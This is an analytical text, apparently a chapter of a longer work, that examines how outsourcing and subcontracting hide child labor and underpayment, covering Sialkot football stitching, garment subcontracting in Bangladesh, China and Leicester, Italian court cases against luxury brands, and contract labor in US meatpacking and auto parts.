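Sialkot's soccer ball manufacturers had much of their stitching done outside factories. Until the late 1980s most balls were leather, and workers had to punch the stitch holes by hand. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Missed the Goal for Workers* (2010) explains that later synthetic panels came already cut and punched, so stitching took less skill and could more easily be done at home. Giving the work out also saved manufacturers the cost of premises and let them cut production when orders fell.

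In the mid-1990s, Sialkot district made about three quarters of the world's hand-stitched footballs. About 40,000 people worked in the trade, 30,000 of them in villages. A 1996 survey estimated that more than 7,000 children between 5 and 14 stitched full-time, and many others stitched after school. American magazines and campaigners publicized the child labor, and the sports brands came under pressure to act.

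On February 14, 1997, the ILO, UNICEF and the Sialkot Chamber of Commerce and Industry signed the Atlanta Agreement. Under the text published by the ILO, manufacturers could join a voluntary program to end stitching by children under 14 within 18 months. Those who joined had to register all their contractors, stitching sites and stitchers, with proof of each stitcher's age, and every site had to be open to unannounced inspection. They also had to set up their own monitoring departments and let an outside body, at first the ILO, check their compliance.

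Manufacturers could not easily meet these terms with stitchers scattered across hundreds of villages, so they paid to build or rent stitching centers and moved the work there. A child stitching at home could stop when somebody knocked, but in a center an inspector could see forty stitchers at once.

The agreement tried to protect the children from the kind of harm UNICEF had described in Bangladesh. It provided for schooling and other help, and its signatories acknowledged that ending child labor without such help could expose children to "new and potentially more serious dangers". If the help was not ready, the other members of the coordinating committee could delay the inspections even if the chamber of commerce objected.

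Before the program began, Save the Children, a British charity that joined it, surveyed a representative sample of village households. *Stitching Footballs*, the report it published in May 1997, found that 81 percent of child stitchers worked to help pay for basic needs such as food and clothing. Their stitching brought in 23 percent of household income on average, and the rest of the family would have had to earn about 30 percent more to replace it. Only 20 percent of the children attended school, and most of the others said their families could not afford it.

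The charity also considered stitching safer than the other jobs open to these children. Two important local trades, surgical instrument making and brickmaking, exposed them to hazards such as heat, sharp tools and harmful dust. The charity warned that removing children from stitching too quickly could push them into such work, and said the program would need at least five years rather than 18 months.

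### Did children stop stitching?

The ILO reviewed the program in November 1998, a year after it began. By then 36 manufacturers, about half of those in the district, had joined, and they made 65 to 70 percent of the district's exports. Half of the 36 had moved their stitching into monitored centers, while the rest still gave some of it to children working at home. Fifteen monitors, working in pairs, covered 379 centers and had found 163 children working there. About 5,400 children attended the program's schools, although many still stitched at home part-time.

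These results come from *Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry* (1999), a report by the International Labor Rights Fund, an American campaign group that later became the International Labor Rights Forum. The report presents them alongside an independent investigation, for which the Fund relied on researchers from a Pakistani organization in Lahore. Between August and October 1998, the researchers visited 23 village stitching centers, chosen at random from several hundred, and found children working in eight.

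Eight out of 23 is 35 percent, but with so small a sample the true share could have been anywhere from about a fifth to just over half. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the monitors' count. If 35 percent of the 379 monitored centers, or about 130, had employed children on an ordinary day, the monitors should have found far more than 163 children in a year of repeated visits.

Adult stitchers explained that the monitors lived locally and everybody knew them, so employers often heard that they were coming and hid the children. Another possible explanation is that some of the 23 centers worked for manufacturers outside the program, whom the monitors did not visit. The researchers came in the slow season, and workers told them that more children worked in the centers when orders picked up.

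The same stitchers said that some work had gone back into private homes, which monitors could not enter. This broke the manufacturers' promises. They also said that some manufacturers had moved stitching to neighboring districts, which the program did not cover. The researchers also heard that children had gone to make surgical instruments, as Save the Children had feared. But the adults said this often happened in the slow season for footballs, so some children may have been moving between the two trades long before 1997.

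The researchers found no program schools in any of the 23 villages, but this is limited evidence against the program. It had 154 schools, and about 1,450 villages in the district stitched footballs, so a random group of 23 villages would have contained only two or three schools on average.

Over its full run from 1997 to 2004, the project withdrew 9,532 children from stitching and kept another 1,440 from starting, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Elimination of Child Labor in the Soccer Ball Industry in Sialkot, Pakistan*. The number withdrawn can exceed the original estimate of 7,000 children because that estimate left out part-time stitchers and new children reached working age every year. But these counts do not show how many other children were still stitching, or how many of those withdrawn later returned.

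The two sides also disagreed about what counted as success. The agreement defined child labor as work by children under 14 that was hazardous or harmful, or that interfered with school. By that definition, a girl who attended class and stitched for an hour at home might not have been a child laborer. But manufacturers had promised to stop all stitching by children under 14, and the Fund objected that Western customers believed the manufacturers had already done so.

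By 2010 the International Labor Rights Forum, which had been among the program's sharpest critics, thought child labor appeared to have decreased in Sialkot but continued where firms gave stitching to homeworkers. A local body had taken over the monitoring from the ILO in 2003 and had 1,997 stitching centers registered with it. The Forum doubted that this body had the money or staff to do much more than look for child workers.

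### Women who could not leave home

The agreement was meant to keep children from stitching, but moving work out of homes also affected women. Save the Children had found that women made up 58 percent of adult stitchers in the villages it surveyed, and that many of them would be unable to travel to a stitching center. Family custom restricted where women could go, and they had to cook and look after children and animals. The charity recommended small centers for women in their own villages. In late 1998 the ILO was preparing to monitor 80 such centers.

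At Saga Sports, a large manufacturer that supplied Nike, the main stitching centers were the easiest workplaces to inspect but the hardest for women to reach. *Soccer Ball Production for Nike in Pakistan* (Siegmann, 2008) found that women and girls made up about 16 percent of the workforce in these centers. They made up half in the smaller sub-centers, and probably a higher share still among people who stitched at home.

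Women who worked at home or nearby often earned less. A Saga sub-center paid 35 rupees a ball, compared with 40 in the main centers. In 2009 the International Labor Rights Forum and local organizations interviewed 218 workers at seven Sialkot manufacturers and their suppliers. At one firm, the median woman working at home earned between 2,000 and 3,000 rupees a month, about half what men there earned and less than half the legal minimum wage of 6,000.

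Firms paid by the ball, so low pay for adults also gave families a reason to let children help. Higher piece rates were among Save the Children's first recommendations. FIFA, the world football federation, had adopted a broader code in 1996 that covered wages and the right to join a union, but the sporting goods industry resisted it. The Fund blamed the Atlanta Agreement, which dealt only with child labor, for the broader code never being put into practice.

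### Nike and Saga Sports

Nike began buying footballs from Saga Sports in 1996. Saga opened 13 stitching centers, some as far as 70 kilometers from Sialkot. The centers had visiting doctors, transport and canteens, and people in the industry regarded them as models. Saga also promised to build schools and joined the monitoring program.

Some of the stitching nevertheless went back into homes. According to Siegmann, observers estimated that about 5 percent of the people making balls for Saga worked at home unofficially, which would be around 400 of its 8,000 workers. Most former employees said Saga's own centers did not use children, but observers confirmed that children stitched for the company, mostly in home workshops. An audit by the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring group, also found child labor.

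Nike announced in November 2006 that it would stop buying from Saga, saying Saga had failed to correct the problem despite repeated requests. Most of Saga's 8,000 workers lost their jobs. Nike found a new supplier in Sialkot, Silver Star, which began production in September 2007 with all its stitching inside one factory. Nike required Silver Star to register every worker as a full-time employee with an hourly wage and social benefits.

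This was a much tighter arrangement, but it employed only 850 people. Silver Star's managers claimed to have hired about two thirds of Saga's former workers, which is impossible if Saga had 8,000. Observers thought 10 percent was more realistic. About 80 percent of Saga's jobs for women disappeared, because few village women could travel to a factory on the edge of the city. In some areas, other manufacturers took over the orders and hired stitchers, but in others nothing replaced the lost work. Some workers reported that piece rates fell.

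Some of Nike's orders went to China and Thailand in the meantime. According to the International Labor Rights Forum, the *China Business Journal* reported in 2009 that one of Nike's main Chinese suppliers had sent football stitching to rural homes without Nike's permission between 2002 and 2007, and that children had done some of it. This shows that Nike had the same problem in a country with no Atlanta Agreement. But nobody has shown that this supplier received orders taken from Saga, so it is not evidence that Saga's child labor moved to China.

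### Machine-made balls

Machines were already replacing hand stitching when Nike left Saga. China and Thailand specialized in machine-stitched balls, while Pakistan depended on hand-stitched ones. American imports of footballs from Pakistan fell from $16.3 million in 2005 to $11.6 million in 2009, while imports from China rose from $26.2 million to $31.1 million. Nike's change of supplier probably accounts for some of Pakistan's loss, but these figures do not distinguish its effect from that of the machines.

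Women who worked at home lost the most work. *A different ball game* (Ahmed, 2019) cites a July 2012 study that found that about 16,000 women who stitched footballs at home in Sialkot district had lost their work because of new technology. Around 2013 a local manufacturer, Forward Sports, began joining the panels with heat instead of thread, and it supplied balls for the 2014 World Cup. Some women retrained with help from UN Women and other organizations. One of them, Razia Sultana, set up five sewing machines in her house and hired other women to make gloves.

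If the figure of 16,000 is roughly right, many women were still stitching at home more than a decade after manufacturers began moving the work into centers. Saga's 5 percent was probably low for the district. The change in technology also makes the Atlanta Agreement harder to judge, because a fall in hand stitching would have reduced child labor even if inspections had no effect.

### Dismissal first, or schooling and inspection first

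| | Clothing in Bangladesh | Footballs in Sialkot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the children worked | In factories | Mostly in homes and village workshops |
| Order of events | Dismissals from late 1992, schools after July 1995 | Schooling and inspection planned together in 1997 |
| Who was covered | Members of the exporters' association | Manufacturers who chose to join |
| Children in the program's schools | 8,067 | About 5,400 by late 1998 |
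| Where children went instead | Stone-crushing, street work, other workshops, housework | Home stitching and, reportedly, surgical instruments |
| Effect on women | Some mothers gave up jobs to look after dismissed children | Many could not travel to the centers |

The order of events probably mattered most for the children. In Bangladesh, those who lost their jobs earliest had up to three years without any help, and the later rule on registration then shut many of them out of the schools. In Sialkot, a family could at least have a school place for a child before the child stopped stitching. But the children's work also differed. Factory children in Bangladesh often worked full days and overtime, while many in Sialkot stitched between school and chores, so they could more easily attend class without giving up all their earnings.

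Inspection was easier in Bangladesh because its export factories already gathered workers under one roof. Sialkot first had to create workplaces that could be inspected. This left women somewhat worse off, and manufacturers could still send balls out to homes for urgent orders. Save the Children's proposal for small village centers and better pay per ball would have dealt with both problems more directly than a single large factory, but it would also have needed many more inspectors.

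Sialkot's program had no effective penalties. The ILO could not punish a manufacturer that broke its promises, and by late 1998 only 16 of the 36 members had paid their dues and supplied details of their stitching centers. Nike punished Saga by canceling its orders, but thousands of people lost their jobs because of stitching that perhaps 400 had done at home. In 1999, the Fund had suggested the milder penalty of refusing any manufacturer a certificate of participation until it stopped using children.

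## Hidden subcontracting by clothing suppliers

Saga Sports had stitching centers that Nike could inspect, but some of its footballs came from village homes. Clothing suppliers often do something similar. A brand places an order with a factory it has approved, and the factory passes all or part of the order to a workshop the brand has never seen.

### How an order leaves the approved factory

Many brands order through a middleman, a company that finds factories in several countries and supervises production. The middleman sends the order to a factory on its approved list. That factory may make the clothes itself or give a step such as sewing, printing or washing to somebody else, and the clothes carry the same label either way.

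In Bangladesh, records of who made an order can stop at the exporter. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, explain that an exporter needs a permit for each order, which lets it import the fabric duty-free. If it subcontracts to another member of its trade association, the association can register the transfer. Transfers to unregistered workshops have no such record. Chowdhury and Shajahan (2021), in *Unboxing the Ready Made Garments (RMG) sector of Bangladesh*, report that exporters also tend to set up a second factory that does not meet all the buyers' requirements and transfer orders there to cut costs. They base this partly on informal talks with owners and staff, and give no figure for how many exporters do it.

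A supplier may also pass on work because it has accepted too much. *Mend your supply chain to prevent a brand disaster* (Saez de Tejada Cuenca, Caro and Lane) gives the example of a factory that makes T-shirts for one brand, then receives a bulk order for swimwear for the same season. If the factory refuses the swimwear, that buyer may not come back. If it accepts and falls behind, it may have to pay a late penalty or send the clothes by air. T-shirts are easy to sew, so the factory gives them to another workshop.

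A busy factory may subcontract even when a workshop charges more than the factory's own usual cost. For example, if sewing a T-shirt costs the factory $1 and a workshop charges $1.20, the factory keeps the work while it has idle machines. Once it is full, keeping the work means finishing late and paying an extra 50 cents a shirt for air freight, which makes the workshop 30 cents cheaper. A low price from the brand is a separate reason to subcontract, because the factory may lose money on the order unless it finds a workshop that spends less on wages or safety.

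### One middleman's 32,477 orders

The best figures on unauthorized subcontracting come from *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021), which analyzed every order that one division of an unnamed middleman in Asia delivered between October 2013 and May 2014. The 32,477 orders came from 30 buyers and went to 226 factories, most of them in China. Suppliers had subcontracted 36.4 percent of the orders without authorization.

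The middleman kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. Suppliers could subcontract, but they were supposed to inform the buyer through the middleman. In practice, they did so only when the subcontractor was on the list. The middleman's employees checked the clothes in each order against the specifications during production. If a supplier had subcontracted the order, it told the employee which factory to visit.

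After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 garment workers, the division began to record these cases. It did not tell the suppliers or penalize them, so they had little reason to lie, and the figures are unusually reliable. The records also mean that the middleman's staff had been visiting unapproved workshops while the buyers did not know their orders were there.

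Most of the 226 factories either never subcontracted without authorization (128) or always did (26). The other 72 did so for about half of their orders.

*Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), a later article for managers by the same researchers, advises brands to start by dropping the factories that always pass orders on. People in the industry call some of these "mock factories", because they pass the buyer's inspection but produce nothing themselves. However, the 26 factories that always passed orders on handled only 6.4 percent of all orders. Dropping them would have removed less than a fifth of the unauthorized subcontracting. The rest came from factories that also did some of their work in-house.

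### What predicted subcontracting

The strongest predictor of subcontracting was whether the factory had subcontracted its previous order. If it had, the next order was 31 percentage points more likely to be subcontracted too. Caro and colleagues think the main reason is overload, since a factory that is too busy for one order is usually too busy for the next. But a supplier might also treat several orders as a batch, for example when they are for the same shirt in different colors. The researchers say their data cannot separate these explanations, though a preliminary analysis suggested that the pattern was stronger in busier factories. *Four Myths*, which is addressed to managers, states more confidently that capacity matters more than price.

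Price had a smaller effect. When a buyer paid 25 percent less than the factory's usual price for that kind of garment, the chance of unauthorized subcontracting rose by about 3 percentage points. This measures the effect of a discount on a single order. It doesn't show what would happen if every buyer paid more, because a factory that always receives low prices also has a low usual price.

Suppliers subcontracted 24 percent of rush orders, compared with 38 percent of orders with more than two months to complete, the opposite of what many people expect. Rush orders are more often for fashionable clothes, which small workshops may be unable to make, while plain garments have long lead times and are easy to subcontract. Managers may also forget an order placed months earlier until its deadline is close. The data record how much time the supplier had at the start, not how much was left when it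 decided to subcontract, so they do not rule out last-minute pressure as a cause.

Unapproved factories received 5.9 percent of orders for major brands, meaning those with their own stores and websites, and 37.1 percent of orders for other buyers. After accounting for differences between factories and orders, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. Major brands placed only 2.2 percent of the orders, or roughly 700. Suppliers may take more care with these orders because a scandal would attract the press, or famous brands may watch their suppliers more closely.

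Caro and colleagues then tested whether a buyer could have predicted the subcontracting. They fitted a simple statistical model to the earlier orders and used it to forecast subcontracting in the later ones, repeating the test with different cut-off dates.

| Information used for the forecast | Share of later orders forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| None: assume that no supplier subcontracts | 48–62% |
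| Price, lead time, size and other features of the order | 51–67% |
| The same, plus how often the factory had subcontracted before | 82–85% |
| Features of the order, plus what the factory did with its previous order | 92–94% |

An order's features did little to help predict subcontracting without the factory's record. The middleman had this record only because its staff had started writing down what suppliers told them. For suppliers with no record, a separate model predicted whether they would subcontract at all, and it was right 63 to 80 percent of the time.

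The forecasts would probably become less accurate if buyers used them to punish suppliers. A factory that expected to lose orders would have a reason to bring the clothes back before the checker arrived, or to claim it had made them itself. Caro and colleagues recognize this danger, and recommend helping suppliers plan their workload and making it easier for good workshops to join the approved list.

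### How far the 36 percent applies

Caro and colleagues do not generalize their figure to the whole clothing industry. Nearly all the orders were for lesser-known North American brands, and the researchers could not see what the same factories made for anyone else. They think the rate might have been higher in normal times, because scrutiny was so high in the months after Rana Plaza. The figure also counts orders rather than garments, and an order could be for anywhere from one item to 240,000.

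Unauthorized subcontracting varied greatly by country. Suppliers subcontracted about half of the orders this way in China, Vietnam and Cambodia, but only 0.15 percent in Bangladesh, or about six of some 4,100 orders. After the disaster, Bangladeshi suppliers may have temporarily stopped the practice or become more careful about what they told the middleman. Either way, the 36 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for Bangladesh.

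Unapproved workshops aren't necessarily bad. According to Caro and colleagues, many unapproved factories in China were safer than the average workshop in Bangladesh but could not afford the paperwork for approval. The data do not identify the subcontractors, so they contain no information about wages, hours or child labor at those workshops.

The data also do not show how much substandard work the approved list had removed from the suppliers' own factories, so the 36 percent figure is not a leakage rate. Some suppliers may have used the same workshops before the list existed.

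### Counting Bangladesh's unlisted workshops

Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, tried to count the factories that brands overlook in Bangladesh. They combined five lists, from the government, two trade associations and two groups of foreign brands, and removed the duplicates they could find. This left 7,179 factories with 5.1 million workers. Most earlier estimates were between 4,000 and 4,500 factories.

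These were registered factories, so the researchers also looked for unregistered ones. In June 2015, survey teams spent three days walking every street in Tongi and Rampura, two districts of Dhaka. They found 479 garment businesses, of which 153 were informal subcontractors that did at least some work for export. These workshops had 55 workers on average. The teams did not ask about working conditions, but they reported seeing what looked like child workers in some of the workshops.

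Anner and Bair (2016), in *The Bulk of the Iceberg*, found serious errors in the combined list. It included the five factories destroyed at Rana Plaza. Many factories appeared twice under slightly different spellings, such as "A J Fashions" and "AJ Fashions" at the same address. A hidden column in the spreadsheet gave four factories a total of 335,000 workers, with 120,000 at one of them. The survey teams had found only 140 of the 377 listed factories in Tongi and Rampura, although Anner and Bair acknowledge that the teams may have missed some or written down the wrong names.

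They concluded that the list contained at least 2,000 factories too many. They preferred a figure of 3.85 million workers, the midpoint between the lowest and highest of several existing estimates. They also found that Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly had failed to mark more than 300 factories as belonging to the brands' safety programs. Correcting this raised the number of workers covered from 2.3 million to 2.75 million. Together, the smaller workforce and the added factories raised the share of workers covered from 45 percent to 71 percent.

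The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016) defended the count in a public letter to its critics, Anner and Bair. The Center said it had already acknowledged that the list included closed factories and left out unregistered ones, and it objected that Anner and Bair had done no fieldwork. Elsewhere it explained that it had chosen to leave even obvious errors in the data. Both points in the letter are fair, but neither supports the total of 5.1 million workers, because closed factories and typing errors do not cancel out missing workshops.

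Later counts are closer to Anner and Bair's for factories that mainly export, though they measure different things.

| Count | Factories | Workers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly | 7,179 | 5.1 million | Any factory on one of five lists |
| Anner and Bair | About 5,000 at most | 3.85 million | The same list, less estimated errors; workers from other estimates |
| Government inspectors, 2021 | 5,146 | Not given | Registered factories, including some that sell only at home |
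| Mapped in Bangladesh, a BRAC University census | 3,723 | 2.8 million | Factories that mainly export |

The inspectors' figure comes from Chowdhury and Shajahan, and the last row from the trade news site Fibre2Fashion. According to an evaluation for the Laudes Foundation, which helped pay for the census, the census sought factories that export more than 80 percent of their clothes. This leaves out many of the small workshops that the argument was first about, because they switch between export orders and the home market. BRAC University researchers used a wider definition in 2017 and found more than 8,000 factories. In *Assessing the true size of the garment industry in Bangladesh* (2017), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights took this as confirmation of its own count.

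The number of people working in the unregistered workshops is still unclear. Anner and Bair assumed for the sake of argument that there were 1,000 workshops with 55 workers each, which would employ 55,000 people, or 1.4 percent of the workforce. The assumed number of workshops is probably too low, because the teams found 153 in two districts that had about 5 percent of the factories on the combined list. If the ratio of informal workshops to listed factories were the same across the country, there would be about 2,900 workshops with 160,000 workers, or roughly 4 percent of the workforce. This is a crude estimate, but even if the true number is twice as high, the great majority of export workers would still be in registered factories.

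The 36 percent of orders in Caro's study and the 4 percent of workers estimated here are compatible, even before considering that they cover different countries. A small share of workers can handle a larger share of orders, since a workshop may do only the printing or washing. Unauthorized subcontractors are also not always informal, because a registered factory with 1,000 workers is unauthorized if it is not on the buyer's list.

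### Leicester and Boohoo

Unauthorized subcontracting also happens in rich countries with wage inspectors. In July 2020, during the pandemic, the *Sunday Times* reported that people at a factory in Leicester, in the English Midlands, were working in cramped conditions for less than the minimum wage, making clothes for the online retailer Boohoo. Boohoo said the factory was not a direct supplier. Caro and colleagues note that the retailer still lost more than £1.5 billion in market value soon afterwards.

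Boohoo asked a barrister, Alison Levitt, to investigate allegations about pay and conditions in Leicester. Her September 2020 report found the allegations substantially true and the company's monitoring inadequate, though she did not find that Boohoo had committed any crime. Researchers at the University of Leicester had already reported in 2015 that many of the city's garment workers earned about £3 an hour, less than half the legal minimum.

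Boohoo's headquarters in Manchester is about two hours by road from Leicester, so distance cannot explain its ignorance. But British law made only the direct employer liable for the minimum wage, as it had under the trade boards, so a retailer had little legal reason to find out who that employer was.

Boohoo later published a list of approved British manufacturers, dropped many others and told suppliers to bring subcontracted sewing in-house. Many Leicester factories closed over the next few years as Boohoo and other retailers bought more clothes abroad. A fall in the number of underpaid workers in Leicester would not show that the new controls had worked, because some of the jobs may have moved to places with even lower wages.

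### Italian courts and luxury brands

Italian prosecutors have taken action against companies at the top of the supply chain. Since January 2024, a Milan court has placed several luxury businesses under judicial administration because their contractors used workshops that exploited workers, many of them Chinese migrants. The businesses were Alviero Martini and a unit of Giorgio Armani, then a unit of Dior in June 2024, a unit of Valentino in May 2025 and Loro Piana in July 2025.

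The court used a law written against the mafia. The law allows a judge to appoint an administrator when a company's business has helped others commit certain crimes, including labor exploitation, even if the company is not a suspect. The court found that the brands had been negligent in checking their suppliers. The brands' managers stayed in place, and the administrator supervised changes in how the brands chose and monitored contractors.

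In the Dior case, electricity records showed that machines ran through the night and on holidays, so investigators did not have to rely on frightened workers. Prosecutors also found that Dior had paid a supplier €53, not counting materials, for a handbag that sold for €2,600 in shops. Loro Piana's contractor had no production capacity of its own and passed the orders to a second firm, which gave them to Chinese-owned workshops. This is the mock factory that Caro and colleagues describe, with one more company in between.

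The court ended the one-year orders on the Armani and Dior units early, in February 2025, after the companies tightened their controls. The one-year orders on Valentino's unit and Loro Piana were due to end in May and July 2026 unless the court extended them. In December 2025 prosecutors asked 13 more fashion companies, including Gucci and Prada, for documents about their suppliers.

These orders gave the brands a strong reason to examine their contractors, because a court-appointed administrator is embarrassing and intrusive even without a fine. The early release of two companies shows that the judges accepted their new procedures, but not whether the people who had sewn the bags were earning more or where they were working by then.

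### Laws that follow the garment

Some laws impose chain liability, which makes a company legally responsible for unpaid wages further down its supply chain. British reformers wanted this for homework before the First World War.

The ILO's 1996 Home Work Convention is more cautious. Countries that ratify it must have a national policy on home work and promote equal treatment of homeworkers and other employees in matters such as pay, safety, social security and the minimum age. Where firms use intermediaries, national law must determine who is responsible for what. The accompanying Recommendation, which is not binding, goes further and proposes that the employer and the intermediary both be liable for the homeworker's pay.

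Fewer than 20 countries had ratified the Convention by 2025, and China, Bangladesh, Vietnam and India were not among them. There is little evidence on whether it has raised homeworkers' pay. Simply comparing countries that ratified it with those that didn't would be misleading, because governments that already protect homeworkers find it easier to ratify.

Australia has one of the most detailed systems for protecting clothing outworkers. Since 2012 its national employment law has treated most of them as employees, even if the firm that gives them work calls them independent contractors. An outworker whose immediate employer does not pay can demand the money from a firm higher up the chain. If that firm refuses, she can sue, and the firm must prove that it does not owe the money. Firms that give out work must also record where it goes and how much time each garment should take.

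The Australian rules directly address two problems that the trade boards in East London could not solve. The employer can no longer put all the responsibility on a poor subcontractor, and the worker does not have to identify every firm between herself and the brand. The rules still leave a gap for retailers that only sell the finished clothes and have no right to control how suppliers make them. An outworker must also be willing to make a claim, and she may lose any further work if she does. No before-and-after survey of outworkers' pay seems to exist, so the case for the system rests mainly on its design.

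California closed a similar gap for brands. A 1999 law made clothing manufacturers guarantee the wages of their contractors' workers, but brands could argue they were only customers, particularly if they ordered through another firm. Senate Bill 62, in force since January 2022, makes anyone who contracts to have garments made liable for the workers' wages, no matter how many contractors are in between. It also bans piece rates except under union agreements, and this ban should make underpayment easier to detect.

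The U.S. Department of Labor found wage violations at 85 percent of the 77 garment businesses it investigated in Southern California in 2016. In 2022, the law's first year, the department found violations at 80 percent of the more than 50 businesses it surveyed, including one contractor that paid as little as $1.58 an hour. Chance could easily produce a five-point difference in samples this small, so these results are not good evidence that the law had reduced underpayment by then.

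They also do not measure how well the law serves its other purpose, getting workers paid after a violation. A small contractor can close and reopen under another name before it pays a judgment, while a brand is easier to find and usually has more money. To judge this, researchers would need to compare the share of owed wages that workers recovered before and after 2022.

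## Contract labor in American meatpacking and Mexico's 2021 outsourcing ban

With contract labor, the employer changes but the work stays in the client's building, whereas a clothing brand loses track of an order when its supplier sends the work to another building. The client hires a second company, which brings in its own employees and is responsible for following the rules on their wages, hours and ages. American officials have tried, with mixed results, to hold the client responsible as well. Mexico went further in 2021 and banned contract labor for a firm's main work.

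### Children on the cleaning shift

Slaughterhouses stop production at night so that crews can clean the machines, and many meat companies leave this work to contractors. One contractor, Packers Sanitation Services, had 17,000 employees and contracts at about 450 meat plants (Shepherd 2023, *Sanitation Company Fined for Child Labor Violations at Meat-Packing Plants*). Federal law forbids anyone under 18 to clean powered meat-processing machines, no matter who the employer is. The ban therefore still applied when a company contracted out the cleaning, and a contractor that used children for this work was evading the law.

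The U.S. Labor Department began investigating the company in August 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that officials searched three plants in Nebraska and Minnesota and found 31 underage workers, some only 13 years old. They then reviewed records for 55 plants and counted at least 102 children at 13 of them, in eight states. According to WATTAgNet, a trade news site, the children worked overnight with hazardous chemicals and cleaned saws and head splitters, and at least three were injured. A department official quoted by Good Morning America said the company's systems had flagged some workers as minors, but the company had ignored the flags.

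Packers Sanitation paid $1,544,076 in fines, or about $91 per employee. The fine for each child was $15,138, the most the law allowed. Raw Story's *Busted* lists fines for three plants, which imply that 75 of the 102 children worked there: 49 at two JBS plants, in Grand Island, Nebraska, and Worthington, Minnesota, and 26 at a Cargill plant in Dodge City, Kansas. Because the children were so concentrated, the 55 plants are a poor basis for estimating child labor at the other 400 or so, especially if officials chose plants they already suspected.

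The department charged the contractor but none of the meat companies. International Business Times' *Meatpacking Firm Fined Over $1M For Employing Children To Clean Slaughterhouse* noted that Tyson, JBS and Cargill ran some of the plants but the findings did not implicate them. No one has shown that they hired Packers Sanitation to use children. The case shows that a banned practice survived inside a contractor, but we can't calculate a leakage rate from it, because nobody knows how many children would have cleaned the plants if the meat companies had employed the crews themselves.

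Cargill then ended its contracts with Packers Sanitation. JBS dropped the company at the plants where investigators had found children, and set up its own cleaning business. In January 2025, JBS agreed with the department to spend $4 million to help children and communities affected by illegal child labor.

Children sometimes kept working at a plant after it changed cleaning contractors. The department found that a cleaning company called Qvest had employed 11 children at a Seaboard Triumph Foods pork plant in Sioux City, Iowa, between 2019 and September 2023. Fayette Janitorial Service took over the contract that month and hired some of the same children. The department fined both contractors.

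### Why firms contract out

The best-known account of why companies do this is *The Fissured Workplace* (2014) by David Weil, an economist who ran the department's Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017. Weil argues that investors press large companies to concentrate on what earns them the most, such as a brand or a product design, and to stop directly employing the people who do other work.

Part of the saving arises because workers compare their pay with that of others at the same employer. Suppose a plant pays its meat cutters $22 an hour, and cleaners would accept $16. If both groups work for the plant, the cleaners will resent so large a gap, and the plant may have to pay them $19. If a contractor employs the cleaners, the plant no longer sets their wage but pays for a clean building, and contractors compete to offer the lowest price. If the winning bid comes to $18 an hour, the plant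 saves $1, and the contractor can pay the cleaners $16 and have $2 left for supervision, insurance and profit.

In Weil's account, the client keeps control of the result by writing detailed standards into the contract and checking that the contractor meets them. A slaughterhouse can specify how clean each machine must be and by what time, while leaving the contractor to find people who will do the work for the contract price. If the contractor breaks the law to do this, the contractor pays the fine, so the client's expected penalty drops to almost nothing. The contractor still risks a penalty, but if it obeys the law, it may lose the bid to a competitor that doesn't.

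Good evidence links contracting to lower wages. Dube and Kaplan found in 2010 that American janitors who worked for contractors earned 4 to 7 percent less than similar janitors whom the client employed directly. For security guards, the gap was 8 to 24 percent. The link between low bids and child labor is plausible but harder to test, because contractors do not record how many children they hire to keep their prices down.

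### A 13-year-old in Hyundai's supply chain

In Alabama, the client was much closer to the work. Reuters reported in 2022 that children were making parts for Hyundai cars. That September, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal court orders Hyundai, Kia auto parts manufacturer to stop employing minors* (2022) announced a court order against SL Alabama, a supplier that had employed children aged 13 to 15. In May 2024 the department sued Hyundai's Alabama assembly plant, the parts maker SMART and the staffing agency Best Practice Service.

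According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2024), the agency hired a 13-year-old girl and supplied her to SMART, where she worked from July 2021 to about February 2022, for up to 50 to 60 hours a week, on machines that pressed sheet metal into body parts. The law firm Buchalter's summary of the case, *Chavez-DeRemer v. HMMA* (2025), adds that her identity documents were inconsistent and that her case came to light only when she failed to come home one evening and the authorities issued a missing-child alert. SMART then told the agency not to send back two other workers who looked underage.

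No court has tested these allegations at trial. Hyundai told Alabama Political Reporter that it had acted at once and reviewed its American supplier network (*Department of Labor files complaint against Hyundai for child labor in Luverne*, 2024). It also objected that the suit would unfairly hold it accountable for what its suppliers did (Fortune, 2024).

By the time the department sued, the staffing agency appeared to have gone out of business. The judge dropped it from the case because an order against a defunct company would be futile, which left Hyundai and SMART as the only defendants (Spezzamonte, 2025, *Hyundai, Parts Co. Must Face DOL Child Labor Suit*).

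### Two ways to reach the client

American law can make the client a joint employer, meaning that two or more companies employ the same worker and each is liable. The Fair Labor Standards Act, which also covers child labor, defines employing to include permitting someone to work. In *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947), the Supreme Court applied that definition to men who cut meat from the bone at a slaughterhouse. They worked under a contract and owned their knives, but the court held that they were the plant's employees because their work was one step on its production line.

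The department's case against SMART resembles that one. SMART's own staff assigned the girl's tasks and decided when she started and stopped, and SMART could bar her from the building. Hyundai's connection to her was less direct, so the complaint relies on its control over SMART as a company. Hyundai's American parent company owned 72.45 percent of the firm that owned SMART. The Hyundai plant took nearly everything SMART made, supplied SMART's robots and molds, and had lent it more than $100 million. Hyundai employees also served as SMART's officers.

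In September 2025 the judge let the case proceed against both companies. Buchalter reports that she found it plausible that Hyundai knew or should have known about the violations, given its alleged control over the supplier. The ruling is a helpful precedent for the department, but few clients have so much control over a supplier. A meat company does not usually own its cleaning contractor or lend it $100 million. In January 2025, however, one meat company, Perdue Farms, did agree with the department to pay about $4 million over children who worked at a Virginia plant. The department said Perdue and a staffing agency had jointly employed them.

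The other tool is a ban on shipping goods, which applies no matter who employed the child. Under section 12(a) of the Act, a producer may not ship goods from an American establishment if illegal child labor took place "in or about" it in the previous 30 days. On that wording, if a child cleans a slaughterhouse for a contractor, the ban covers all the meat leaving it for the next 30 days, even if the child never touched any.

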